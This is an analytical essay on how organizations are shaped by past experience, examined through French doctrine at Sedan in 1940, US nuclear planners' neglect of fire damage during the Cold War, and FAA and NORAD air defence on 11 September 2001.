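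French officers never entirely agreed on doctrine. Passmore recounts that in 1925 five of eight senior corps commanders wanted to abolish the small infantry combat groups developed during the war, because they thought reserve sergeants could not lead them. A commission kept the groups but gave them strict rules against improvising. A new instruction in 1936 allowed more initiative and manoeuvre, and during the quiet months before May 1940 the army accepted specialized patrol units that Pétain had resisted. The change was gradual, much as Allison's model predicts, but by 1940 the army was no longer simply following the 1921 instruction.

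### The Maginot Line and the march into Belgium

The Maginot Line was a chain of forts along the German border, which France built mostly in the early 1930s and named after André Maginot, a minister of war. Its planners wanted to protect the frontier while the reserves mobilized, and to hold a long stretch of it with few troops so that the best divisions could fight elsewhere. They expected the Germans to go around the line through Belgium, and it worked in the sense that the Germans did.

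The view of command behind methodical battle also strongly influenced the design of the Maginot Line. The planners chose huge underground forts over many small blockhouses because they feared that men in blockhouses would fight in small groups connected only by telephone. In the forts, Passmore notes, officers would always be able to watch their soldiers.

The strategy behind the line started from France's smaller population. In a 1936 article, reprinted as *The French Army in 1936* (Empires and Revolution, 2018), a French general compared 41 million French with 66 million Germans, noted Germany's stronger industry, and concluded that France could consider war only with allies. According to Shuster's *Trying Not to Lose It* (2023), the plan that followed was for France and Britain to defend for about two years, build up their forces, and then attack. General Maurice Gamelin, the supreme commander,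 would meet the Germans in Belgium, away from the industrial region of northern France, and gain the support of 22 Belgian and 10 Dutch divisions. These gave the Allies 151 divisions to Germany's 135.

Gamelin took the extra divisions from his reserve. His first plan, in September 1939, kept much of the French Seventh Army near Reims, from where it could have reached Sedan. In March 1940 he assigned the whole army to advance rapidly towards Breda in the Netherlands, about 240 kilometres from Sedan. His subordinate General Alphonse Georges objected that the main German attack might come in the centre. Gamelin replied that he could not abandon the Dutch.

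Gamelin's plan corrected the mistake of 1914, when France attacked in Lorraine and underestimated the German advance through Belgium. For several months he was also right to expect the main German attack in Belgium, as in the previous war, because the first German plans put it there. Hitler found those plans too predictable, and early in 1940 he adopted General Erich von Manstein's proposal to send most of the tanks through the Ardennes, the wooded hills of southern Belgium and Luxembourg. Shuster points out that Gamelin might have done better to look one war further back, to 1870, when the Prussians trapped a French army at Sedan.

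### Two weeks or three and a half days

French commanders thought an army could cross the Ardennes, but only slowly. In 1934 Pétain called the forests impenetrable, provided the army prepared them for defence. The general staff expected a German force to need five to nine days to get through the hills, and did not expect a serious attack on the Meuse for about two weeks. It assumed the Germans would have to bring up heavy guns and ammunition along narrow roads before trying to cross a defended river, as French doctrine required of French troops.

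In 1938 General André-Gaston Prételat ran an exercise in which seven German divisions, some of them motorized and supported by two tank brigades, attacked through the Ardennes. He calculated that they would reach the Meuse in 60 hours and cross it in another day. The defence in the exercise collapsed so completely that officers wondered whether publishing the result would damage morale. The German offensive of May 1940 closely matched his estimates. The leading tanks reached the river after about 57 hours, and the infantry crossed the following afternoon, some three and a half days after the offensive began.

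Prételat's faster estimate was ignored, but he also believed that people with pendulums could detect troop movements, and during the war he circulated practitioners' names to his subordinates. General Franz Halder, the German army's chief of staff, made much the same professional judgement as French officers who expected a long pause at the Meuse. When German generals tested their plan in February 1940, Halder thought a proper attack across the river impossible before the ninth or tenth day. General Heinz Guderian, who was to lead the tanks, wanted to attack on the fifth.

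Other warnings came closer to the attack. In March 1940 a member of parliament, Pierre Taittinger, inspected the defences at Sedan and found them "entirely inadequate". On 11 April General Charles Huntziger, whose Second Army held the sector, asked for four more divisions to work on its defences, and his superiors refused. Around the end of April the French military attaché in Switzerland reported that the Germans would attack between 8 and 10 May, mainly towards Sedan. Yet on 7 May, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Neglecting the Sedan Sector*, Huntziger said he did not believe the Germans would ever consider attacking there.

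The state of the sector reflected that belief. The 55th Infantry Division, mostly reservists over thirty, held Sedan. It received 422 of the 16,000 mines sent to Second Army. Most of its 103 bunkers were unfinished, and the men spent so much time pouring concrete that they hardly trained. When one lieutenant ordered firing practice with an anti-tank gun in a quarry, his superiors confined him for fifteen days.

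The Germans crossed the Meuse without waiting to bring up as much artillery as the French expected. Guderian had 141 artillery pieces against 174 on the French side, and an officer trained in methodical battle would reasonably have concluded that Guderian was not ready to attack. The Germans relied instead on aircraft, which bombed the French positions for hours. Even so, the crossing nearly failed. At Donchery, on the right of the attack, French guns destroyed most of the boats, and at first only one officer and one man got across.

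In the centre, the attack went much faster. According to Weapons and Warfare, by 5.30 p.m. on 13 May the Germans held enough of the far bank for engineers to start a bridge. The infantry had advanced 2.5 kilometres from the river by 7 p.m. and about three kilometres further by 10 p.m. The bridge was ready by 11 p.m., and tanks began to cross.

Also at 7 p.m., General Lafontaine, commander of the 55th Division, received two infantry regiments and two battalions of light tanks for a counter-attack. Weapons and Warfare reports that he issued the order nine hours later, about five hours after the German bridge was ready. A counter-attack planned around the German position at 7 p.m. was out of date by 10 p.m. When the French tanks advanced in the morning, they met German tanks that had arrived since the previous evening.

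Doctrine only partly explains those nine hours. On the evening of 13 May, French gunners near the village of Bulson had fled on a rumour of German tanks, although none had yet crossed the Meuse, and fleeing soldiers were blocking the roads. Lafontaine would have had trouble attacking quickly under any doctrine. The influence of doctrine is clearer in the next day's events. General Flavigny arrived with an armoured division and a motorized one, strong enough for a serious counter-attack. He postponed it and spread his tanks in small groups across some 20 kilometres of front to block the roads and seal the gap, as the regulations recommended.

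Senior officers had the same expectation. They remembered that breakthroughs in the First World War had slowed as troops tired and supplies fell behind, and, as Weapons and Warfare's *The Sedan sector in detail* observes, they remained sure that this one would too. Before the attack, that expectation had made it seem that Sedan could wait for reinforcements, and once the Germans had crossed the Meuse, it made a one-night delay seem acceptable.

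### Doctrine, politics and intelligence

Historians who explain the defeat often answer different questions. Some ask why France had a defensive, slow-moving army, which did not by itself make defeat certain. Others ask why that army lost in 1940.

Robert Doughty's 1985 study of French doctrine is the standard statement of the "last war" argument. History of War's review, also titled *The Seeds of Disaster*, describes a doctrine built on the assumption that a future war would resemble the later stages of 1914–1918. Doughty did not attribute this to stupidity. Another review, the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *The seeds of disaster* (2019), emphasizes his evidence that the French army had money, held open debates, ran experiments and understood the importance of the tank. The army had studied its experience carefully and drawn a coherent doctrine from it, which suggests that study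 alone may not free an organization from precedent.

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, Barry Posen studied who could make an army change, comparing France, Britain and Germany between the wars using organization theory and balance-of-power theory. The first predicts that armies left alone will innovate little and prefer attack, which brings them larger budgets and more independence. The second predicts that politicians will intervene as foreign threats grow. In Britain, civilian ministers did push a reluctant air force towards fighters and air defence. French politicians needed British help, and a defensive strategy suited that need because it gave British forces time to arrive and made France look like the victim. But the politicians did not examine how the army would fight. Édouard Daladier, prime minister when the war began, gave Gamelin complete freedom to draft the plan.

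Posen's account explains French strategy better than French tactics. A wish for British help can explain why Gamelin sent his armies into Belgium, but not why a division took nine hours to order a counter-attack.

*Imagining War* (Kier, 1999) examines how French officers understood the limits that politicians set. The French left feared that a professional army might threaten the republic and wanted short service for every citizen. At the end of the 1920s, parliament reduced conscription to one year. Officers were convinced that one-year soldiers could manage only a defensive and tightly controlled battle, so they planned for that kind of battle. Kier argues that this conviction came from the army's own culture, and that officers elsewhere might have asked more of the same recruits.

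The change in the length of service provides a rough test of Kier's argument. Parliament restored two-year service in 1935, and the army issued its more flexible instruction in 1936. This sequence supports her argument, since officers allowed more initiative once they had longer to train their men. But new anti-tank guns, mortars and faster tanks were arriving at the same time, and the head of the infantry cited these weapons and German rearmament as reasons for the revision. The reform also did little for the men at Sedan, most of whom had done their service years before.

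Neither Posen nor Kier settles why France lost so quickly. *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, Porch's review of Kier's book, rejects the claim that doctrine caused the defeat and blames poor execution. The battle of Gembloux gives this view some support, because it shows that the doctrine could work when better-trained troops met the attack they had prepared for. On 14 and 15 May, on the Belgian plain where Gamelin had expected the main attack, French troops with about 400 tanks stopped a German corps with about 600. The French held a continuous line with plenty of artillery behind it, and withdrew mainly because the front had broken further south.

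In *Strange victory*, May (2000) argued that the decisive failure lay in intelligence. German forces were measurably inferior to those of France and its allies, even in tanks, he wrote, and Germany's top commanders considered the attack a long-odds gamble. A German victory therefore depended heavily on surprise. According to Shuster's account of the book, French intelligence had found many clues to an attack through the Ardennes, but nobody had put them together. In the German war games, by contrast, an intelligence officer, Ulrich Liss, played the Allied commanders and predicted that they would rush into Belgium and react slowly to the threat in the south.

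May's explanation is the most convincing for the first three days, because it explains why the best French divisions were in the wrong place. It is weaker for what came next, because by the evening of 13 May Lafontaine knew that the Germans had crossed at Sedan, although false reports of tanks caused confusion. Doughty's explanation is more convincing from then on, and Kier's helps to explain why the officers and men at Sedan found it so hard to do anything they had not rehearsed.

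### The same war, other lessons

The German army had fought the same trench war. After 1918 General Hans von Seeckt had hundreds of officers study it, and they concluded that small groups of infantry could break a front if junior leaders were free to exploit weak points. German assault troops had done this in the spring of 1918, although their offensives later failed from exhaustion and lack of supplies. French officers concentrated on the failure, and they were right that ordinary divisions holding deep defences had worn down elite German troops.

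Each army's circumstances influenced the lesson it chose. The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to 100,000 long-service volunteers and banned it from having tanks and most heavy artillery. A small professional army without heavy guns had good reason to think about speed, and it had years to train each man. France had short-service conscripts, a large stock of artillery from the war, and a frontier to hold while its reserves assembled. *A Clash of Military Cultures* (Corum, 1994) compares how the two armies handled new technology. The comparison is useful, but it can't separate the effect of open-mindedness from the effects of treaty terms, budgets and conscription laws.

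The German army was also less united behind its new methods than the result suggests. Halder wanted to wait at the Meuse. General Ewald von Kleist, Guderian's immediate superior, wanted the main effort further west and confirmed this in a letter on 18 April, but Guderian ignored him. German officers later praised their tradition of leaving subordinates free to choose how to carry out a mission, but Passmore cites the historian Marco Sigg's argument that this tradition often covered plain disobedience by generals such as Guderian and Erwin Rommel. Some of the advance's speed would therefore have surprised the German high command as well as the French.

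### An experiment with a fictional crisis

Gamelin's officers had good reasons to compare 1940 with 1914, since the enemy, the frontier and the roads were the same. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested whether irrelevant similarities to a past war could also influence people's judgement. In an experiment reported in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), he gave political science students a description of an invented crisis in which an aggressive dictatorship threatened a small democracy. He asked them to recommend what the United States should do, on a scale from staying out to military intervention.

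Every student read about essentially the same crisis, but Gilovich varied some incidental details. In the version that hinted at the Second World War, refugees fled in railway boxcars, officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall, and the text called the expected attack a "Blitzkrieg". In the version that hinted at Vietnam, the refugees used small boats, the hall was named after Dean Rusk, secretary of state during that war, and the attack was a "Quickstrike". None of these details affected what intervention would cost or whether it would succeed, but students who read the Second World War version recommended more forceful intervention.

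Because Gilovich chose the details himself, his study can show cause and effect, which archives rarely can. It also shows what historians might miss when they look for analogies in speeches and memoranda, as they usually do. A student could hardly have defended a recommendation by mentioning boxcars, so this kind of influence might leave no written record.

It is hard to generalize from these students to officials. The students read a short text, worked alone, and would not have to live with the consequences, whereas an official has more information, usually more time, and colleagues who may object. Experience could make officials less likely to be misled by superficial resemblances, or it could give them more past cases to be reminded of, and a study of students cannot show which. The experiment makes it plausible that irrelevant reminders sometimes affect decisions about war, but it provides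 very little evidence about Gamelin, who had spent months on his plan and could give reasons for it.

### How far the slogan fits France

The slogan is most accurate about time. French staffs took a definite expectation of how fast an attack could develop from 1914–1918, and kept it despite an exercise that had produced a much better figure. Neither missing information nor political interest easily explains Flavigny's decision to block roads. A quicker counter-attack on the night of 13 May might still have failed, given the panic around Bulson, but it would have met German infantry without tanks.

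The slogan is misleading about strategy. Gamelin went to Belgium to gain divisions, keep Britain in the war and spare French industry. He deliberately put these aims first, having discussed a possible German attack through the Ardennes and set it aside. The move was a bad gamble once he had given up his reserve, because he then had no second plan if the Germans came elsewhere. A general with no memory of 1914 could have made the same mistake for the sake of the same allies.

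The slogan also cannot explain why one army won and the other lost, because both had built their methods on the last war. People tend to apply it only to the losers. After their victory in France, German commanders expected another short campaign when they invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. By December their advance had stalled outside Moscow.

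## American nuclear planners and fire damage, 1945 to the 1990s

The Americans who planned nuclear attacks during the Cold War inherited their way of measuring bomb damage from the Second World War, which their side had won. They had no disaster behind them comparable to the First World War, which had taught French officers the methods they used in 1940. From the late 1940s, the American planners calculated how far the blast from each weapon would wreck buildings, but left out the fires it would start. In *Whole World on Fire*, Eden (2003) asked why this practice lasted for half a century, even though the larger weapons would usually have destroyed more by fire than by blast.

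### Blast and fire from one weapon

A nuclear explosion over a city ignites paper, wood and furnishings across a wide area almost at once. The fires merge and heat an enormous volume of air, which rises and draws in cooler air from the edges at hurricane force. Physicists call this a mass fire, more commonly known as a firestorm. It is much faster than the fires that destroyed London and Chicago, which advanced along a front. In the American Physical Society's *Physics & Society* (2005), Eden writes that the 15-kiloton explosion at Hiroshima, equal to 15,000 tons of TNT, caused a mass fire that burned out 4.4 square miles within hours.

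Fire matters more as weapons get bigger. The distance at which blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the yield W, the energy of the explosion. Heat thins out with the square of the distance, so the range of a given dose of heat grows with the square root of the yield, if one ignores what the air absorbs:

R_blast ∝ W^(1/3)

R_heat ∝ W^(1/2)

The blast from a weapon 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb reaches 2.7 times as far, and the heat up to 4.5 times as far.

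Eden's main example is a 300-kiloton weapon exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon on a clear day. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr 2004) quotes her estimate that a mass fire would cover 40 to 65 square miles. The lower figure corresponds to a radius of 3.5 miles. The quotation gives the upper radius as 6.4 miles, but a circle of 65 square miles has a radius of about 4.5 miles, so the intended number was probably 4.6.

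The blast radius depends on how much damage a planner wants. Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* lists the effects of a one-megaton (1,000-kiloton) explosion at 8,000 feet. An overpressure, or pressure above normal, of 10 pounds per square inch (psi) collapses most factories and commercial buildings and reaches 3.0 miles. At 5 psi, which reaches 4.4 miles, typical houses are still destroyed. Multiplying these distances by the cube root of 0.3, about 0.67, gives rough figures for Eden's weapon:

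| Effect of a 300-kiloton weapon | Radius (miles) | Area (square miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Blast, 10 psi | 2.0 | 13 |
| Blast, 5 psi | 2.9 | 27 |
| Mass fire, lower estimate | 3.5 | 40 |
| Mass fire, upper estimate | 4.6 | 65 |

A planner who wanted to flatten factories and counted only blast would expect the weapon to destroy 13 square miles, but fire would probably burn three to five times that area. The ratio varies with the target because strong buildings collapse only close to the explosion, so the difference is smaller for houses. A 1990 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon's office for research on weapons effects, estimated a larger gap, with fire reaching two to five times as far as blast.

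The physicist Peter Zimmerman objected that Eden had chosen a burst height that wastes blast. Zimmerman (2005), in *Book Review on Fire*, used the cube-root rule to calculate that a 300-kiloton burst comparable to Hiroshima's would be at about 5,000 feet. Harold Brode, a physicist who had spent his career on weapons effects, thought the lower burst was reasonable against the Pentagon, which has several floors underground. The blast figures in the table assume a burst at about 5,400 feet, close to Zimmerman's height, and the fire still extends further. The comparison is only approximate because the fire estimates assume a burst at 1,500 feet.

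### How blast became the measure

Eden traces the practice to American air doctrine from before the Second World War. The officers who studied targets wanted to destroy particular installations with high explosive, and they asked whether a bomb of a given size would knock down a given factory. American bombers also burned whole cities during the war, but precision bombing remained the doctrine.

After World War II, the US Strategic Bombing Survey sent teams to Hiroshima and Nagasaki with instructions to measure blast damage. According to Brode's letter *Book Review on Fire* (2005), the teams documented the fires thoroughly but several times expressed annoyance that fire made the blast damage harder to assess. The first methods for predicting damage from atomic bombs date from 1947 and 1948, according to *City on fire* (2004) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

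By the early 1950s, analysts in Air Force intelligence had developed the Vulnerability Number system, which rated each kind of target by its resistance to blast. A planner could combine the rating with a weapon's yield and distance from the target to estimate the chance of destroying the target. The engineers who helped develop the system, such as Nathan Newmark of the University of Illinois, were experts on how structures respond to sudden loads, but nobody recruited comparable experts on fire.

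Nuclear tests then supplied more data on blast. Before an explosion on 17 March 1953, testers in Nevada made a wooden house highly fire-resistant to measure the blast damage. John Lewis, who planned Defense Department tests until 1974, recalled in a letter in Physics Today's *Book Review on Fire* that engineers ran heat experiments separately to keep the effects from interacting. They mostly tested simplified structures that suited their theories. As these results replaced the Japanese data, he wrote, the fire damage "faded in importance". Lewis also blamed the schedule, because the Atomic Energy Commission controlled the tests and the engineers rarely had time to analyse one before the next.

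Blast damage had become the planners' organizational frame, their settled view of the problem. Eden adapted the term from "technological frame," which the sociologist Wiebe Bijker used for communities of practitioners. Bijker started with the practitioners, while Eden starts with the organization's history and goals, which influence whom it hires. The Air Force wanted to know about collapsing buildings, so it hired people who understood them, and they answered the question well.

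Their answers became what Eden calls knowledge-laden routines, procedures with knowledge of the physical world built into them. The Vulnerability Number system is her central example. An officer who didn't understand shock waves could still use it to get a good prediction of blast damage, but it had no number for fire.

The process reinforced itself as planners funded research that improved their existing system for predicting blast damage. The improvements made blast seem naturally predictable, while fire seemed unpredictable by nature because planners had no system for predicting it. This resembles the competency trap that Levitt and March described, except that the planners had never built a fire procedure that could compete with the old one. Brode wrote that he spent his first few decades working on blast largely because the government emphasized it.

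### Warnings before 1961

Some people in government knew that the calculations omitted fire. In 1952 analysts at Project RAND, the Air Force's civilian research arm, estimated that a five-megaton bomb dropped on a city would cause a firestorm extending as far as four miles. They briefed officials up to President Truman.

The strongest objections came in late 1960, when a new Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff, under the commander of the Strategic Air Command, produced the first integrated plan for nuclear war. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, told his senior officers that "many firestorms" were certain. Thomas Gates, the secretary of defense, worried that counting only blast might inflate the number of weapons required. George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's science adviser, visited the staff and reported that it had neglected heat, the fires it would cause, and fallout.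 Eisenhower told an aide that the briefing had frightened him, but he and Gates left office in January 1961.

In its June 1961 reply, the planning staff concluded from a review of Hiroshima and Nagasaki that firestorms "may or may not occur", and argued that the Nagasaki bomb had not caused one. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, later argued that it had, and that the sides of the valley had channelled the fire like a fireplace.

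Ignorance of fire therefore cannot explain the omission, at least by 1960. But Kistiakowsky could not give the planners a table of fire radii to replace the one they had, so an officer could not use his criticism, however accurate, to work out how many weapons to remove from a particular target.

### Brode's attempt to make fire predictable

In the late 1970s Brode proposed to develop a method, then missing, for predicting fire damage. The Federal Emergency Management Agency paid for the first exploratory work, and the Defense Nuclear Agency then funded more. In a 1983 report, Brode and his colleague Richard Small argued that a nuclear explosion starts so many fires at once that a large area fire must develop quickly. They said weather and civil defence would affect the fire, but planners could still predict its damage about as reliably as blast damage.

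Other researchers had worked on fire before Brode and Postol. The Nautilus Institute's *Lynn Eden/Hal Brode Nuclear Correspondence* lists models of fire spreading through cities and records of civil defence fire-research meetings in the 1960s and early 1970s. The government had therefore paid for research on nuclear fire, though not as part of its targeting system. Eden (2006), *Response to My Critics*, attributes the disagreement over whether firestorms can be predicted partly to scale. The researchers who thought firestorms unpredictable used models built from small-scale processes, while Brode and Postol analysed the heating of a whole region. If thousands of fires together create their own wind, a planner has less need to know which building ignites the next.

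Late in 1983, a public controversy over "nuclear winter", the theory that smoke from burning cities could cool the climate, brought Brode more funding. His team eventually worked with the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the war planners. They predicted the combined blast and fire damage to 50 example targets, then to 300, and showed how to add fire to the existing Vulnerability Number system. This made adoption easier, because planners could have kept their familiar procedure while changing some of its results.

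Progress was still slow. Officials asked whether the differences in damage justified the time and cost, and repeatedly wanted another year of work. In 1988 Brode was told by letter that fire predictions were still a long way off. The government nearly included fire in its war planning in early 1991, but later that year or in 1992 (Eden gives both dates), the planning staff dropped the project and ended the research. Interest revived for a time in the mid-1990s, but in October 2004 the war plan still did not count fire as a means of destroying targets.

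Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the planning staff's deputy director, decided to stop. He doubted that anyone could predict fire, and he thought planners did not need to, because "fire is gravy" in an attack that was already devastating without it. The Cold War had just ended, and senior officers saw little reason to rebuild a method that worked.

Colley's reasoning makes sense if the number of weapons is already fixed, because fire adds nothing when blast is certain to destroy the target. But it does not address the question Gates had asked in 1960, which was whether the plan needed so many weapons. It also leaves out the people living outside the blast radius. In May 2002, American officials trying to prevent a war between India and Pakistan used an intelligence estimate that a nuclear exchange would kill twelve million people. That estimate also omitted deaths from mass fire.

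### Was fire too uncertain to count?

Zimmerman (2005), reviewing *Whole World on Fire*, gave a simpler explanation of why planners left out fire damage. Nobody had a reliable way to calculate mass fires until the 1980s. Until the 1970s nuclear weapons were scarce enough that planners had to use each one as effectively as possible, and overworked officials did the job they had been given. A commander who must destroy a missile base has good reason to count only the effects he can rely on.

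Eden's evidence weakens this account but does not refute it. Much of the uncertainty about fire resulted from what planners chose to study, so it cannot fully explain that choice. Brode claimed that planners could have included fire as early as 1948, 1954 or 1958. His claim is hard to test because it concerns what earlier researchers might have achieved, and he had his own method to defend.

Planners also tolerated a great deal of uncertainty about blast. According to a guide for staff officers that Eden cites, predictions of blast range could be wrong by 30 per cent in either direction. For the 5 psi radius in the table, that means anything from 2.1 to 3.8 miles, and the larger radius covers more than three times the area of the smaller. According to Eden, fire predictions were no less certain, and the exceptions, such as torrential rain, were rare and had probabilities that planners could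 calculate.

Eden relies on Brode and Postol for that claim. She acknowledges that she treated the science as settled although the political argument was not, and that the physical world might not behave as Brode and Postol expected. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson asked whether Brode's team had adjusted borrowed computer code to fit conditions that nobody understood well. Eden replied that such adjustments mattered less in calculating weapons effects than in designing weapons, but called her research on the question preliminary. No large experiment could settle the question, because the 1963 test ban had ended nuclear explosions in the atmosphere.

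Zimmerman's explanation is stronger for the early years than for 1991. He maintained that bombs of around 20 kilotons do damage at greater range by blast than by fire, and Eden's strongest claims concern weapons of about 100 kilotons or more. Blast may therefore have been a reasonable measure for the bombs the early planners had, but their successors kept it for weapons many times larger. By 1991 uncertainty was a much weaker explanation, because the planning staff had helped to test a working method for predicting fire damage on 300 targets and then decided not to use it.

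### Interest, habit and memory

According to a summary printed with Eden's article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, ignoring fire allowed planners to demand a far larger arsenal than necessary. Readers could easily take this to mean that the Air Force ignored fire to get more bombs. A document Burr published gives this suspicion some support. In it, John Morse, an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in 1957 that a Pentagon study had recommended counting "bonus" effects and using smaller weapons, and that the Pentagon had suppressed the study and destroyed every copy.

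In her letter *Book Review on Fire*, Eden (2005) rejects organizational interest as the explanation for the omission of fire damage. Lewis and Brode, who had both worked inside the system, also denied a conspiracy, though insiders might be expected to. The better evidence is that people with no stake in the Air Force's budget also measured damage by blast. In 1957, when Gerard Smith, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, explained the effects of an attack on the Soviet Union to the secretary of state, he used blast pressure as his measure. Self-interest may have made the Air Force slow to correct the omission, but it does not explain why Smith also left out fire.

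It is harder to say how many weapons were added by leaving out fire damage. Burke complained that the 1960 plan demanded so much destruction that the damage to facilities at Hiroshima would not have met its standard. Planners with such standards might have used fire predictions to be more certain of destroying each target, and kept just as many weapons.

This case separates the effect of routine from the effect of vivid memories better than the French one does. The American planners had no lost war to avoid repeating, and the most vivid events they could remember involved fire. American bombers had burned Japanese cities in 1945, and Hiroshima had burned within hours of the atomic bombing. If such memories had guided the planners' calculations, fire would probably have been among the first kinds of damage they counted.

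## Air defence on 11 September 2001

On the morning of 11 September 2001, nineteen al-Qaeda members hijacked four airliners in the eastern United States. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon. The fourth crashed in a field in Pennsylvania after its passengers fought back. Nearly 3,000 people died.

Two organizations shared the job of responding to a hijacked plane. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran air traffic control, and the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command, had the fighter jets. They had a written procedure for working together, and tapes and radar data from that morning show, often to the second, how people used it. *We Have Some Planes*, the first chapter of the 9/11 Commission's official 2004 report, reconstructs who knew what and when.

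### The hijacking protocol

The procedure started with the pilot, who was supposed to report the hijacking by radio or set the transponder, which transmits the plane's identity and altitude, to the code 7500. The controller would tell a supervisor, and the news would go up through management to a hijack coordinator at FAA headquarters. The coordinator would ask the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon for an escort. The centre would seek approval from the office of the secretary of defense, and the order would then go down NORAD's chain of command. A fighter would then follow five miles behind the airliner, report anything unusual and help with search and rescue if necessary.

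According to the Commission, the protocol assumed that the plane would stay easy to identify, that there would be time to pass the request through both chains of command, and that the hijackers did not plan to use the plane as a missile. These assumptions were reasonable for most earlier hijackers, who wanted prisoners released, money or passage to another country, and therefore needed to land. Nobody had hijacked several planes at once anywhere in the world for more than thirty years.

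NORAD's mission covered any threat to North American airspace. But the United States and Canada had created it in 1958 to defend against Soviet bombers, and its officers came to see their job as stopping attacks from outside. After the Cold War, the number of US bases with fighters on alert fell from a peak of 26 to seven, each with two fighters. All four hijackings took place in the airspace of the Northeast Air Defense Sector, which could call on two of these bases, Otis in Massachusetts and Langley in Virginia.

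Airport security also relied on an older view of the threat. A computer system selected eight of the nineteen hijackers for extra attention, and an airline employee selected two more because he found them suspicious. In almost every case, the only consequence was that staff kept the man's checked bags off the plane until he had boarded. This was a sensible precaution against a bomber who checks a bag and doesn't board, but it did nothing to stop hijackers who boarded with knives.

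### When the military heard

All times in the table are in the morning, and the takeover times are the Commission's estimates.

| Flight | Takeover | Controllers suspect a hijacking | Military first told | Crash | Military's warning of the hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:14 | 8:25 | 8:38 | 8:46, North Tower | 9 minutes |
| United 175 | 8:42–8:46 | 8:53 | 9:03 | 9:03, South Tower | None |
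| American 77 | 8:51–8:54 | About 9:20 | 9:34, as missing | 9:37, Pentagon | None |
| United 93 | 9:28 | 9:32 | 10:07 | 10:03, Pennsylvania | None |

When American 11 stopped answering, the controller in Boston did not at first think of a hijacking. The hijackers turned off the transponder at 8:21, and the controller's supervisor told him to follow the procedure for a plane with no radio. He realised it was a hijacking about four minutes later, when he heard the voice of a hijacker who had probably meant to address the passengers but pressed the wrong button.

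The Boston managers then reported up the FAA's chain of command, as the protocol required, but they also tried to contact the military directly. They tried an alert base in Atlantic City, unaware that it no longer had that role, and at 8:38 they reached the Northeast Sector. The person who answered asked whether this was "real-world or exercise". General Larry Arnold, who commanded NORAD's forces in the continental United States, also departed from the protocol. He recalled telling the sector to send up the fighters and "get authorities later". Even with these shortcuts, the fighters from Otis took off about six minutes after American 11 had hit the North Tower.

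One controller in New York was handling both American 11 and United 175. He was searching for American 11 when United 175's transponder code changed, and he took about four minutes to notice the change. A colleague tried to alert the regional managers, but they were discussing a hijacked plane, presumably American 11, and refused to be disturbed.

Controllers in Indianapolis mistook the hijacking of American 77 for a crash. The plane vanished from their screens at 8:56, and the controller, who knew nothing of the events in New York, concluded that it had suffered a serious failure and crashed. His centre asked Air Force search and rescue and the West Virginia police to look for wreckage. The screens showed no trace of the plane for more than eight minutes because of the way the software processed radar signals and poor coverage in the area. When it reappeared, the people still searching were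 looking west along its planned route. The plane flew east towards Washington for 36 minutes without anyone noticing. Missing information explains most of the failure to track it, although the expectation of a crash influenced where people looked.

The protocol did more to delay action on United 93. FAA headquarters knew of the hijacking at 9:34. Two minutes later the Cleveland centre asked whether anyone had requested fighters, and offered to call a nearby base itself. Boston had contacted the military an hour earlier without asking permission. The FAA's national command centre told Cleveland that people much higher up had to make that decision. At 9:49 the command centre raised the matter again, and someone at headquarters answered that "everybody just left the room". Nobody at headquarters ever requested fighters.

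### The fighters from Langley

At 9:21 the FAA mistakenly told the Northeast Sector that American 11 was still in the air and heading for Washington. The sector ordered two fighters up from Langley to get between the reported plane and the capital. They took off at 9:30 and flew east over the Atlantic when they should have flown north towards Baltimore. They were about 150 miles away when American 77 hit the Pentagon.

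The Commission gives three reasons why the fighters flew east. The order left out the target's distance and location, which such orders normally included. The base used a standard flight plan, meant to get fighters out of the local airspace quickly, which sent them east for 60 miles. The lead pilot and the local controller both assumed that this plan replaced the original order.

Nobody had told the lead pilot why he was flying. "I reverted to the Russian threat," he said later, adding that he had expected a cruise missile from the sea. When he saw the Pentagon burning, he thought the enemy had got a missile past him.

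The Commission's three reasons are enough to explain why the fighters flew out to sea, and it does not claim that they went to look for Russians. But the pilot's assumption that the threat was Russian may help to explain why flying out over the ocean did not strike him as odd. It also shows what a trained person may fall back on when his orders don't identify the enemy. A single sentence over the radio about hijacked airliners would probably have corrected him.

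The Pentagon probably could not have been defended even without the error. The military learned of an unidentified plane near Washington only a minute or two before the crash, and the pilots had no authority to shoot. For more than two years, NORAD's public account made the fighters' flight look better planned than it was. Its officials testified in 2003 that they had sent the Langley fighters up in response to American 77, United 93 or both. The tapes and logs show that the fighters had been chasing a plane that had already crashed.

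### Why the passengers changed their minds

On United 93 the hijackers killed or injured several people, forced the rest to the back and announced that they had a bomb and were returning to the airport. The passengers and crew began making phone calls, and in at least five of them they discussed the World Trade Center attacks with people on the ground. According to one call, they voted on whether to rush the hijackers. They attacked the cockpit at 9:57, 29 minutes after the hijacking began. FAA headquarters also knew of the hijacking for 29 minutes before the plane crashed, and never asked for a fighter.

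The revolt on United 93 depended on news of the attacks in New York, which the passengers received partly by luck. Heavy traffic at Newark had delayed take-off by more than 25 minutes, and the hijackers waited 46 minutes after take-off to attack, longer than any other team. News alone may not have been enough. On American 77, Barbara Olson telephoned her husband, the solicitor general, who told her about the two earlier crashes, but the Commission describes no revolt on that plane. She may have had too little time to tell other passengers, or too few of them may have believed it.

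Some passengers had worked out what the hijackers intended without confirmed news. At 9:00, about three minutes before United 175 crashed, Peter Hanson called his father from the plane and said he thought the hijackers meant to fly into a building. Another passenger had just told his mother that people on board were thinking of storming the cockpit.

The passengers also needed nobody's permission to act on the news they heard. In the FAA, the controllers who knew about a hijacking could not order a fighter into the air, and the people who could request one were in meetings. A passenger who believes that the hijackers will land has good reason to sit still, but once he believes that they will crash the plane, he has little to lose by fighting. By contrast, an official who wrongly orders a fighter to shoot down an airliner kills everyone on board, and several reports that morning were wrong.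 NORAD sent fighters after Delta 1989, which nobody had hijacked.

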